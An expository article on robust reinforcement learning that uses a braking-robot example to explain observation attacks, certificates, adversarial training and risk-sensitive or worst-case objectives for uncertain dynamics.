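# Observation Perturbations and Dynamics Uncertainty in Robust Reinforcement Learning

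## Where errors enter the loop between agent and environment

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent takes an action, which changes its surroundings, called the environment, and then receives a numerical reward. Over many repetitions, the learning algorithm shifts the agent towards actions that bring more reward. Much of this training takes place in simulators because trials on physical machines are slow and expensive, but no simulator matches the machine exactly. Robust reinforcement learning is the study of how to keep a trained agent working when conditions at deployment differ from those in training.

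In most of this research, either the agent receives false observations or the environment responds to its actions in an unexpected way. Work on uncertain responses is older. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Moos, Hansel and colleagues (2022) trace it to studies in the 1970s of decision problems with imprecisely known probabilities, and to the robust control theory that engineers developed in the 1980s. Researchers began studying attacks on a learned agent's inputs only around 2017, after the discovery that tiny changes to an image could mislead a neural network.

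A wheeled robot that must brake before a wall is enough to show both.

### The braking robot as a Markov decision process

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). Its state s describes the situation completely enough that knowing the past would not improve a prediction of what comes next. For the robot, the state is its distance from the wall and its speed. In each state the agent picks an action a, which for the robot is either to roll on at constant speed or to brake. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. This robot's policy is to brake whenever the distance is 0.8 m or less.

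The transition kernel P(s'|s,a), also called the dynamics, gives the probability of each next state s' after action a in state s. Suppose the robot chooses an action every 0.05 seconds, travels at 2 m/s and decelerates at 4 m/s² when it brakes on a dry floor. From 0.8 m, rolling leads to 0.7 m, still at 2 m/s, and braking leads to about 0.705 m at 1.8 m/s. On a floor with patches of grit, the kernel would spread its probability over several next states.

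The reward r is +10 when the robot comes to rest before the wall, −100 when it hits the wall, and 0 otherwise. The return is the sum of rewards over the whole run, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The value V^π(s) is the expected return from state s under policy π. The Q-function Q^π(s,a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s plus γ times the expected value of the next state. From 0.8 m on a dry floor, the robot needs ten steps and half a metre to stop. With γ = 0.99, the value of that state is therefore 10 × 0.99⁹, or about 9.1.

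### One time step

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of more than sixty simulated tasks, sets out the order of events within a step and places a possible "disruptor" at each stage.

```
TRUE STATE s_t            distance and speed
     |                    error: a shove, or a start too close to the wall
     |  sensor
     v
OBSERVATION s̃_t           the reading that reaches the policy
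     |                    error: the reading is false
     |  policy π(a | s̃_t)
     v
ACTION a_t → ã_t          command chosen → command carried out
     |                    error: the brakes deliver something else
     |  dynamics P(s' | s_t, ã_t)
     v
NEXT STATE s_{t+1}        error: the floor has less grip than the model
     |
     └──> true state of the next step
```

The policy chooses actions from s̃, but the next state depends on the true s. Gu and colleagues also include a disruptor for the reward signal, which matters while the agent is still learning from the reward. An error in the true state can be as simple as a bad starting position. *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark for simulated piano-playing hands, shifts the pose of each hand at the start of a run.

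If the rangefinder reads 0.4 m too high, the reading is 1.2 m when the robot is 0.8 m from the wall, so the robot keeps going. It starts to brake when the reading falls to 0.8 m, but by then it is 0.4 m from the wall and needs 0.5 m to stop. It hits the wall at about 0.9 m/s.

If the sensor is repaired but the floor is wet, full braking slows the robot at only 2 m/s² instead of 4. The robot still brakes 0.8 m from the wall, as the rule prescribes, but it needs 1 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 0.9 m/s.

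Measuring only the impact would not distinguish the sensor error from the wet floor. In the sensor case, the policy chose the wrong action for the true state, and the floor responded as the model predicts. In the wet case, the policy chose the action the designer intended, but the floor responded differently. Both errors are small in a single step. One step of braking on the wet floor leaves the robot 0.1 m/s faster than it should be, and about eleven such steps in a row cause the collision. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that perturbations compound along the trajectory in reinforcement learning, unlike in supervised learning, where a model makes one prediction at a time.

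### When the sensor errs with known probabilities

An MDP assumes that the agent knows the state. The partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) drops that assumption. It adds a set of possible observations o and a probability O(o|s) of each observation in each state. Since one reading can come from several true states, a good policy has to use the history of readings and actions. It can summarize that history as a belief b, a probability for every possible state. After action a and observation o, the update is

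b'(s') ∝ O(o|s') · Σₛ P(s'|s,a) b(s),

where ∝ means "up to a factor that makes the probabilities sum to one". The sum predicts where the robot should be, and O(o|s') reweights the prediction by how well it fits the reading.

Suppose a robot is equally likely to be 0.8 m or 0.4 m from the wall. Its rangefinder shows 0.8 m with probability 0.9 if the distance is 0.8 m and, because of a stray reflection, with probability 0.1 if it is 0.4 m. One reading of 0.8 m raises the probability of the greater distance from 0.5 to 0.9. If errors are independent, a second such reading from the same position raises it to almost 0.99. But if the sensor is stuck, the second reading adds no information, and the same calculation wrongly raises the probability to almost 0.99. The accuracy of the belief therefore depends on the accuracy of the probabilities in O and P.

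Work on observation adversaries does not assign probabilities to false observations. The state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP), for instance, specifies only which false states an adversary may show the agent, and evaluates the policy under the most harmful of them.

### Expected and worst-case return

Suppose the floor is wet on one day in twenty. Without discounting, the fast policy, "brake at 0.8 m", earns 10 on dry days and −100 on wet ones, an average of 4.5. A slower policy that always stops but loses six points for lateness earns 4 every day. A designer who maximizes expected return would pick the fast policy, while one who maximizes the worst case would pick the slow one.

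For uncertain dynamics, Moos and colleagues write the worst-case objective as

max over π of min over P in U of E[Σₜ γᵗ rₜ],

where U, the uncertainty set, contains the kernels that the designer wants to guard against. Chance does not vanish from this expression. Once the opponent has fixed a kernel, the return is still an average over whatever randomness that kernel contains. An earlier proposal from 1994 went further and assumed the worst possible transition at every step, which in effect removed chance from the model and made the resulting agents very conservative. Even the milder version has a price. If the nominal model (the kernel used in training) was already close to reality, the policy that ignored the uncertainty does better on the real system.

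Some objectives fall between the average and the worst case. In *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) score a return X by (1/β) log E[exp(βX)] with a negative β. For small β this is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance, so it penalizes variable returns. With β = −0.01, the fast policy's score drops from 4.5 to about 0.45, while the slow policy's stays at 4. A designer using this objective would choose the slow policy without assuming that every day is wet.

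### Total variation distance

To compare a small error with a large one, the theory needs a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The usual choice is total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that the two give to any event:

TV(p,q) = max over events E of |p(E) − q(E)| = ½ Σₓ |p(x) − q(x)|.

If a braking attempt ends in a stop with probability 0.9 on one floor and 0.7 on another, and otherwise in a collision, the total variation distance between the two outcome distributions is ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. Expected rewards on the two floors can differ by at most this distance times the range of the reward. With a reward of 10 for a stop and −100 for a collision, the range is 110 and the limit is 22. The expected rewards are −1 and −23, so their difference equals the limit.

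The same distance between probability distributions can measure the effect of errors at two points in the loop. A false reading of the state changes the agent's action distribution from π(·|s) to π(·|s̃), and a change in the environment, such as a different floor, changes the distribution over next states. Moos and colleagues report that the analysis of the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP) uses the distance between action distributions to bound how much performance a policy can lose.

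Total variation distance ignores how far apart the outcomes are. Suppose one step of braking leaves a robot at 1.8 m/s on a dry floor and 1.9 m/s on a wet one. If both floors are perfectly predictable, the total variation distance between the outcomes is 1, the maximum, and it would still be 1 if the two speeds were much further apart. Some work on uncertain dynamics therefore uses the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart the outcomes are.

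### Certificates for a step and for a trajectory

A certificate is a proved bound that holds for every perturbation in a stated set. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021), a framework for certifying policies that choose the action with the highest Q-value, defines two kinds. The per-step certificate is the largest ε for which no change to the observation of size ε or less alters the action, so π(s + δ) = π(s) for every such change δ. The trajectory certificate is a lower bound on the return when an adversary may change the observation by up to ε at every step.

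At 1.2 m from the wall, the robot brakes instead of rolling only if the reading error reaches 0.4 m. At 0.8 m, the slightest overestimate makes it roll instead of brake, so a per-step certificate fails there for any useful ε. Yet with errors of up to 0.2 m, the robot is always braking by the time it is 0.6 m away, stops at least 0.1 m from the wall, and never has a negative return. A per-step certificate can also hold for an unsafe policy. If a robot never brakes, no reading changes its action, so its certificate is perfect, but it hits the wall every time.

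For a neural network nobody can read these margins off a rule. Wu and colleagues average the Q-values over random Gaussian noise of size σ added to the observation, which makes them change slowly as the observation changes. If q₁ and q₂ are the averaged values of the best and second-best actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the action is safe within a radius of

(σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)],

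where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. With σ = 0.1 and values of 0.9 and 0.5, the radius is about 0.064. More noise makes the function smoother but also narrows the gap between the actions, so there is a best σ for each task. For the return, they either smooth the trajectory as a whole, which bounds an average or a percentile, or search through the action changes that the perturbations could cause, which gives an absolute bound.

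The certified radius applies to the noise-averaged policy, which may not be the one an operator wants to run. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) trains groups of agents to find routes. The methods that added smoothing after training had the largest certified radius, 0.207, but the performance of the deployed policy collapsed. Adding smoothing noise of 0.10 to any of the trained policies cut the success rate without an attack to about 65%. The unsmoothed policy was deployed, and the certificate was used only to check its smoothness.

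Two certificates with the same perturbation size can also cover very different adversaries. Wu and colleagues allow a change of up to ε at every step, whereas Li and colleagues give the adversary one budget for the entire run. If that budget is 0.4 in the Euclidean norm, the adversary can introduce four errors of 0.2 m and none afterwards.

Both works keep the transition kernel fixed. The robot's guarantee against sensor errors of 0.2 m depended on a stopping distance of 0.5 m. On the wet floor the stopping distance is 1 m, so the robot crashes even with a perfect sensor.

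### Four ways to build an opponent

Moos and colleagues sort the field by the part of the loop that an imagined adversary controls during training or analysis.

| Design | What the adversary changes | Braking robot |
|---|---|---|
| Transition robust | The kernel, within an uncertainty set | Braking anywhere between 2 and 4 m/s² |
| Disturbance robust | External forces on the agent | A push towards the wall |
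| Action robust | The action, after the policy has chosen it | Some throttle mixed into the brake command |
| Observation robust | The state that the policy receives | A reading up to 0.4 m too long |

In a robust MDP, the designer judges a policy by its worst expected return over an uncertainty set. This model took its modern form in 2005 and belongs in the top row. Disturbance designs use the control theory idea that a change in a physical parameter is equivalent to a force. For a 10 kg robot, losing grip on the wet floor is equivalent to a 20-newton push towards the wall, but only while the robot is braking. Unlike a wet floor, a constant push would also speed up the robot when it is rolling.

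Research on action robustness uses two main models. In one, the executed action is a weighted average of the agent's action (weight 1 − η) and the adversary's (weight η). In the other, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability η. If the agent brakes at 4 m/s² while the adversary applies full throttle, which alone would accelerate the robot at 4 m/s², a weighted average with η = 0.25 slows the robot at only 2 m/s², much as a wet floor might. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes action robustness as less explored than robustness to state adversaries.

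Other papers categorize the sources of error differently. *OmniPiano* groups observations, actions and rewards together as signals and puts gravity and friction in a separate environment category. *Reward-Preserving Attacks* divides attacks into those on observations and those on dynamics, and notes that sampling a few physical parameters once per episode tends to produce more plausible environments than letting an adversary intervene at every step.

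The four-way scheme is based on where the adversary acts, which may differ from where the designer expects errors. Moos and colleagues define robustness as coping with changes in the environment, and they interpret much of the work on observation attacks that way, because training on false states repeatedly puts a policy in unexpected situations, much as a change in the physics would. The SA-MDP is an exception because it was intended to address sensor errors. In one 2018 study described in their survey, agents trained on falsified observations coped better with altered physical parameters in simulation, but the study offered no theory of why training against one kind of error should protect against the other.

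## Policies that act on a falsified state

The first defences against false observations came from image classification. Researchers attacked the agent during training, hoping it would learn to cope with the attacks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, found that this often failed to make agents robust and sometimes made them perform much worse. They attributed these failures to the lack of a theory specific to reinforcement learning, and proposed the SA-MDP to supply one.

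### The strongest adversary against a fixed policy

An SA-MDP is an MDP plus a perturbation set B(s), the set of states an adversary may show the policy when the true state is s. For a rangefinder that errs by up to 0.2 m, B(s) contains every state with the true speed and a distance within 0.2 m of the true one. The adversary is a function ν that picks one state ν(s) from B(s) for each s. At each step the policy draws its action from π(·|ν(s)), and the environment transitions from the true state s. Zhang and colleagues assume that ν depends only on the current state and does not change over time. Most attacks at the time met this assumption, because an attack on a network with frozen weights produces the same perturbation whenever the same state recurs.

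If the policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP of its own. Its actions are the false states in B(s), and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Standard theory then guarantees that a strongest adversary exists and that it has no need to randomize. The policy's value under this adversary, Ṽ, satisfies the Bellman equation

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ' P(s'|s,a) [R(s,a,s') + γ Ṽ(s')].

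Fixed-point iteration computes Ṽ. It starts from any guess, evaluates the right-hand side for every state, and repeats with the result. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge. The kernel P stays fixed throughout. The same attack can also be written as uncertainty about P, because a false reading only changes the probability of each action.

### Three states and no best policy

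Finding the best policy is harder than evaluating a given one. Zhang and colleagues show why with an example of three states arranged in a ring. In each state the agent can stay or move on to the next. It receives a reward of 1 for moving on from S₁ or staying in S₂ or S₃, and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.99, the best policy without an adversary moves on from S₁ and stays in S₂ and S₃, and it has a value of 100 from every state.

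If the adversary can show any state in place of any other, it shows S₂ when the agent is in S₁, so the agent stays and earns nothing. In S₂ and S₃ it shows S₁, so the agent moves on and earns nothing. The policy that was optimal without the adversary now has value 0 in every state. A policy that tosses a coin in every state has value 50, because the adversary cannot influence an agent that behaves the same way whatever it observes.

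| Policy | Value under attack from S₁ | From S₂ | From S₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal without an adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always move on | 34 | 33 | 33 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Stay with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 61 | 66 | 63 |
| Stay with probability 0.99 | 43 | 85 | 71 |

Zhang and colleagues give the first four rows, and the last two follow from the same Bellman equation. Of the eight deterministic policies, six stay in some states and move on in others, so the adversary can always make them take the unrewarded action and keep their value at zero. The other two are "always move on", which is worse than the coin-flip policy in every state, and "always stay", which is worse in S₁. No deterministic policy does at least as well as the coin-flip policy in every state, which could not happen in an ordinary MDP.

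Randomizing does not produce a policy that is best from every starting state either. To be best from S₂ and S₃, a policy must be worth 100 there, so it must always stay when shown S₂ or S₃. It must also stay when shown S₁, since the adversary can show S₁ to an agent in S₂. The only such policy is "always stay", which is worth nothing from S₁. The last two rows of the table show that more staying helps from S₂ and S₃ and eventually hurts from S₁. A designer who knows where runs begin can still find the best policy for that starting point, though it may differ from the best policy for another. Much later work maximizes an average over starting states.

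These results cover policies that depend only on the current observation. Suppose the agent in the ring also remembers its rewards. It can stay once, and if that earns 1, it is in S₂ or S₃ and keeps staying. If staying earns 0, it is in S₁, so it moves on once and then stays. This policy ignores the falsified observations and has value 99 from S₁ and 100 from S₂ and S₃.

### How much value an attack can remove

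With no optimal policy to aim for in general, Zhang and colleagues bounded the damage that an attack can do to a given policy:

max over s of [V^π(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ α · max over s and over ŝ in B(s) of TV(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)),

where α = 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²] · max|R|.

If false readings hardly change the action probabilities, the policy loses little. The coin-tossing policy has a distance of 0 and loses nothing.

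For most other policies the bound is too large to be informative. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, γ/(1−γ)² is 9,900 and α is about 19,800. Values under these rewards lie between −100 and 100, so no attack can cost more than 200. A total variation distance of only 0.01 already puts the bound at 198. (The published α is itself about 1% too small, because the proof leaves a factor of 1/(1−γ) out of one term. Restoring it gives 2·max|R|/(1−γ)², or 20,000.)

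This size is partly justified, because occasional errors can greatly reduce a policy's value. Suppose the right action gives a reward of 1 and changes nothing, while the wrong one gives −1 then and at every later step. A policy that never errs is worth 100. If false readings make it err with probability 0.01 per step, its value falls to about −0.5, because over a long run it has many chances to make a mistake that it cannot undo. In a task where mistakes do little harm, the same distance might barely lower the value, but α depends only on the discount factor and the largest reward, so it has to cover the worst task. For example, the braking robot's abrupt switch at 0.8 m gives a distance of 1, which makes the bound useless, although the robot tolerates errors of 0.2 m.

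### Training for smoothness

The inequality is more useful as a guide to training, because it identifies a quantity to keep small. Zhang and colleagues add a penalty for behaving differently in s and in nearby false states. For robot control they build on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. The policy draws each motor command from a normal distribution whose mean μ(s) comes from a neural network. Total variation distance is awkward to compute here, so they replace it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, using TV ≤ √(KL/2). When both distributions have the same covariance Σ, the penalty is

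κ · ½ Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s)),

where the sum runs over states met in training and κ sets the strength. If the command has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a false reading shifts its mean by 0.1, the KL divergence is 0.02 and the total variation distance is at most 0.1. That is a fairly smooth policy, but with α at 19,800 the bound on its loss is 1,980, ten times the largest possible loss.

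Computing the penalty requires searching for the worst ŝ, and plain gradient methods cannot start from ŝ = s because the gradient there is zero. Zhang and colleagues either add random noise to the search or use convex relaxation, which computes an upper bound on how much the network's output can change.

The experiments used tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, in which jointed bodies learn to move. The adversary could change every number in the normalized observation by up to ε. On a simulated humanoid with ε = 0.075, standard PPO earned a reward of 5,271 without an attack and 884 under the strongest of five attacks, while PPO with the penalty earned 6,624 and 6,074. The older defence, which attacks the agent in half of its training steps, earned only 234 even without an attack at test time. On the one-legged Hopper, the penalty raised the reward under attack by less, from 734 to 1,403.

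In the video game Pong, changing each pixel by at most 1/255 lowered a standard agent's score from a perfect 21 to −21. An agent trained with the penalty still scored 21. Convex relaxation proved that no such change could alter any of its actions during the test games, so its return was also certified. Most tasks do not allow such a simple proof.

Strong penalties can lower the return even without an attack. On Hopper, raising κ to 1 reduced it to 1,436, from about 3,700 at a better setting. Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, instead build smoothness into the network, so that no action's score can change by more than the largest change in any input. If the best action's score exceeds the second-best by more than 2ε, a perturbation of size ε cannot change the choice. This condition can be checked from the network's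 output.

### Adversaries that learn and agents that remember

A smooth policy can still follow a bad plan. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, describe an agent that must cross a valley by either a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wider one. The narrow bridge is better in clear weather, but the wide one is better in fog. Making the agent steer more smoothly on the narrow bridge does not teach it to take the wide one. Nie and colleagues' method has the same limitation because its network learns by copying a teacher that trained without an adversary.

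Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, isolate the problem in a small grid world with no neural network. The policy is exactly optimal, but the adversary can repeatedly send the agent into a trap by shifting the agent's apparent position by one cell.

Training a second neural network on the adversary's own MDP can reveal such weaknesses in larger tasks. The adversary needs to run the policy repeatedly but doesn't need to inspect its weights. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, standard PPO earned 7,117 without an attack, 489 under the best earlier attack, and −660 under the learned adversary, which made it run backwards. Robustness figures therefore depend on which attacks the researchers tried, and a stronger attack can lower them later.

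If the adversary is fixed, each true state produces false readings with fixed probabilities, so the agent faces a POMDP with O(ŝ|s) = ν(ŝ|s) and can benefit from memory. In the grid world, a POMDP solver found a controller with eight memory states that almost cancelled the attack's effect.

A defence against one fixed adversary may fail against the next. In the three-state ring, an agent that knows the adversary's code can decode it: "S₂" means S₁, and "S₁" means one of the other two. It would earn the full 100 until the adversary changed its code. The 2021 method therefore trains the agent and the adversary in turns, and gives the agent a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents for each method and reported the one with median robustness, here with ε = 0.15:

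| Training method | Ant, no attack | Ant, worst of six attacks | HalfCheetah, no attack | HalfCheetah, worst of six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 5,687 | −872 | 7,117 | −660 |
| Standard PPO with memory | 5,696 | −513 | 5,609 | −886 |
| Smoothness penalty | 4,292 | 2,511 | 3,632 | 3,028 |
| Learned adversary | 4,894 | 33 | 5,417 | 2,170 |
| Learned adversary and memory | 5,612 | 716 | 5,766 | 2,485 |
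| Learned adversary, memory and penalty | 5,359 | 3,765 | 6,157 | 4,806 |

Memory alone gives no protection, presumably because an agent that never encounters false readings has no reason to use its history to correct them. On Ant, a four-legged robot with a 111-number observation, training against the learned adversary helps much less than the smoothness penalty. The combination does best on both tasks, which fits the paper's view that an agent can fail because its network's output changes sharply with small changes in input or because its plan is poor.

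Nakanishi and colleagues point out that training in turns also doubles the interaction with the environment. They use the sign reversal described above to avoid the second round of training. For a fixed policy, the adversary's value function is the negative of the agent's value function under attack, so the agent's value estimates can also guide the adversary.

### Perturbations that leave the best action unchanged

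The three-state example depends on an adversary that can make a state look like one that calls for a different action. Haoran Li and co-authors question how often that happens in practice. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024), they define the intrinsic neighbourhood of a state s as the nearby states that share its optimal action, and they assume that every state an adversary may show lies in that neighbourhood. Their later paper, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025), builds this restriction into a model, the intrinsic state-adversarial MDP (ISA-MDP).

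Under the restriction, optimality and robustness no longer conflict. The ordinary optimal policy takes the same action for every false state it may see, so an attack does not reduce its value. No other policy can do better under attack, because acting on false states still amounts to following some policy in the original MDP. There is therefore a deterministic, memoryless policy that is optimal under attack. In the ring, the adversary could still swap S₂ and S₃, where staying is best, but it could no longer disguise S₁.

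Haoran Li and co-authors argue that in complex environments the difference between the ISA-MDP and the SA-MDP is negligible, since few states have a nearby state with a different best action. But a small set of states can still matter if every run passes through it. For example, a robot's best policy may be to roll until the last safe moment and then brake. The states around that moment are a small fraction of all possible states, but the robot crosses them each time it stops, and even a small overestimate of the distance there causes a collision. The ISA-MDP's restriction is safer where acting slightly early or late does little harm.

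### The December 2025 comparison

Training may not find a policy that is both optimal and robust, even if one exists. *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compares standard training, which maximizes return without an attack, with adversarial training, which maximizes return under the strongest attack. The two have the same optimal policy in an ISA-MDP, but they produced very different results on four MuJoCo tasks. The last two columns show BARPO, the paper's proposed remedy.

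| Task (ε) | Standard, no attack | Standard, worst of six attacks | Adversarial, no attack | Adversarial, worst | BARPO, no attack | BARPO, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (0.075) | 3,081 | 79 | 2,101 | 1,001 | 3,684 | 1,340 |
| Walker2d (0.05) | 4,662 | 336 | 2,095 | 1,270 | 4,732 | 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah (0.15) | 5,048 | −213 | 1,412 | 1,079 | 4,837 | 3,181 |
| Ant (0.15) | 5,381 | −3,107 | 1,709 | 1,648 | 5,024 | 2,825 |

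Adversarial training reduced the return without an attack by between about a third and almost three quarters. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. On Ant, the adversarially trained agent has the higher average return only if attacks of this strength occur in more than about 44% of runs. On HalfCheetah, the threshold is about 74%. Li and colleagues note that strong malicious attacks are comparatively rare in deployment.

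They trace the loss to how the policy is optimized. Policy gradient methods improve the return in small steps and stop where no small step helps. The strongest adversary lowers the objective wherever a policy is fragile, which creates regions of low value between good policies. The learner then gets stuck on a policy that is robust but has a poor return. In a small ISA-MDP, about a third of the starting policies got stuck this way.

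BARPO weakens the adversary during training by having it pick the false state that most changes the action distribution, as measured by KL divergence. The strongest adversary would pick the one that most lowers the return. BARPO also mixes in some of the standard objective. It has a higher return than standard training on Hopper and Walker2d, with or without an attack, and on Ant and HalfCheetah the break-even attack rate falls to about 6%. BARPO beats adversarial training in every column of the table, so much of the return that adversarial training lost was not a necessary result of making the policy robust.

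BARPO still loses between 34% and 64% of its return under the worst of the six attacks, whereas the optimal policy of an ISA-MDP would lose nothing. Training may not be finding that policy, as the paper suggests, or some of the perturbations may change the best action, in which case the ISA-MDP does not describe these tasks. The returns alone don't show which explanation is correct, because the experiments limit perturbations only by size and nobody knows the optimal policy for a simulated ant.

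## Random, unknown and adversarial dynamics

The phrase "uncertain dynamics" can describe three different problems. Suppose a legged robot takes 100 steps across a floor, and each slip costs 1.

The floor may have scattered slick spots, so that each step slips with a known probability of 0.1, independently of the others. Over 100 steps, the expected loss is 10, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3. Fewer than one run in a thousand has more than 20 slips.

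Alternatively, the whole floor may be wet, so that every step slips, or dry, so that none does. The designer does not know which and assigns a credence (degree of belief) of 0.1 to the wet floor. The loss is either 100 or 0, so its expected value is again 10, but its standard deviation is 30.

Finally, an opponent may decide at every step whether the robot slips. It chooses a slip each time, and the loss is 100.

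With scattered spots or an unknown floor, the chance of a slip on any single step is 0.1, so one step is not enough to tell them apart. Slips on scattered spots are independent and partly average out over many steps, while a wet floor affects every step. Over 10,000 steps, the expected loss is 1,000 in both cases, but the standard deviation is 30 with scattered spots and 3,000 with the unknown floor.

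Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that remains when the model is known exactly, and epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of a fixed fact. Petrik's lecture slides *Safe RL* (2023) give the example of a farmer controlling pests, who faces aleatoric uncertainty about the weather and epistemic uncertainty about how the pests respond to a pesticide.

This distinction matters only if the floor's condition stays fixed. If the condition were redrawn before every step, the slips would be independent again. More generally, Grand-Clément (2026) shows in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that when nature draws a new kernel independently in each period, only the average kernel affects the expected return.

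### Matching the objective to the uncertainty

Scattered spots and an unknown floor both have an average loss of 10, so expected return cannot distinguish them, but risk-sensitive objectives can. Howard and Matheson introduced these objectives for MDPs in 1972. One common form is the exponential criterion used earlier for the braking robot. Here β is positive because slips count as losses. With β = 0.1, the criterion gives 10.5 for scattered spots and 77 for the unknown floor.

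Another common choice is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 0.1, CVaR is about 15.5 for scattered spots and 100 for the unknown floor.

Both criteria count every source of variation in the loss. A designer who worries only about having the wrong model can first average over the randomness within each candidate kernel, and then ask how bad the resulting expected loss might be. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, study criteria of this kind. In the usual form, the policy minimizes the smallest y for which

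Pr( E[loss | P] ≤ y ) ≥ 1 − ε,

where the outer probability is the designer's credence over kernels P. Scattered spots involve only one kernel, so y is 10 at every confidence level. For the unknown floor, y is 100 at 95% confidence and 0 at 85%. The jump comes at 90%, so a small change in the credence given to a wet floor can reverse the designer's decision.

| Criterion | Scattered spots | Unknown floor |
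|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 10 | 10 |
| Exponential criterion, β = 0.1 | 10.5 | 77 |
| CVaR, worst tenth of runs | 15.5 | 100 |
| Percentile over models, 95% confidence | 10 | 100 |
| Opponent controls every step | 100 | 100 |

The last row is the right objective only if someone controls the slips. If the spots are scattered, the chance of 100 slips is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and a designer who plans for them will give up a lot of performance for almost no benefit.

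Some designers have partial knowledge of the probabilities. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, represent this knowledge with nested sets of parameters, each with a confidence level. Suppose a designer is 90% sure that the slip probability is at most 0.15 and knows nothing more. The worst belief consistent with this puts probability 0.9 on a slip probability of 0.15 and probability 0.1 on a slip probability of 1. The expected loss is then 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 100 = 23.5.

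Delage and Mannor found that some percentile problems can be solved efficiently and others are highly intractable. A common approach to the intractable ones is to optimize a worst-case objective instead. Russel's *A Short Survey on Probabilistic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes methods that use data to build an uncertainty set containing the true kernel with probability at least 1 − δ. A policy's worst expected return over that set is then a lower bound on its true expected return, with the same confidence. The adversary in this calculation only represents uncertainty about the kernel. The bound can be loose, particularly when the set is rectangular, which means that the worst kernel can be chosen separately for each state.

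### When data and adaptation help

Suppose the robot can also walk carefully, which prevents slips but carries a penalty of 0.3 per step. With scattered spots, the average penalty for a normal step is 0.1 regardless of earlier slips, so the robot should always walk normally and gains nothing by remembering its slips.

When the floor is unknown, the robot can tell from its first step whether it is wet. If it walks normally until it slips and carefully afterwards, it loses nothing on a dry floor and 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7 on a wet one. Its expected loss is 3.07 and its worst loss is 30.7, compared with 10 and 100 for a robot that always walks normally.

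The designer might also pay to test the floor beforehand. A perfect test would reduce the expected loss to 0.1 × 30 = 3. The test is worth up to 7 for a robot that cannot change its gait during a run, but only 0.07 for one that can. If the spots are scattered with a known frequency, the test is worth nothing. *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, an earlier paper by Delage and Mannor, proposed a strategy for deciding when to pay for actions that reduce uncertainty about the parameters.

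An opponent can behave well during a test and cause slips later, so past steps guarantee nothing about future ones. The best loss the robot can guarantee is 30, by walking carefully throughout. The adaptive robot loses less if the opponent never acts but can lose 30.7 if it does, so adaptation does not improve the worst case. However, an opponent with a fixed habit, such as the adversary in the three-state ring that always used the same code, is in effect an unknown fact that an agent with memory can learn.

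Designers often face dynamics that are both random and unknown. Suppose the slip probability is constant but unknown, and the robot slipped 20 times in 200 trial steps. An approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 0.058 to 0.142, so the worst expected loss over the next 100 steps is about 14.2. With 2,000 slips in 20,000 trial steps, the worst expected loss falls to about 10.4. More trials would bring it closer to 10, but independent slips would still give the loss a standard deviation of about 3.

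Adaptation can also come too late, as when a robot's first slip breaks it. In Petrik's farming example, one episode takes a year, and a failed crop can be catastrophic.

### CVaR and an opponent with a budget

Although risk and model error are different things, some risk-sensitive objectives are mathematically identical to worst-case ones. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, proved such a result for CVaR. Their opponent multiplies the nominal probability of each transition by a factor δₜ, and the adjusted probabilities must still sum to one. Along every possible run, the product of the factors must not exceed a budget η:

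δ₁ × δ₂ × … × δ_T ≤ η.

The highest expected loss this opponent can cause equals the CVaR of the original loss at level 1/η.

A run's probability is the product of its transition probabilities, so the opponent can make any run at most η times as likely. To do the most harm, it multiplies the probabilities of the worst runs by η until they sum to one. Those runs originally had a combined probability of 1/η, and their average loss is the CVaR.

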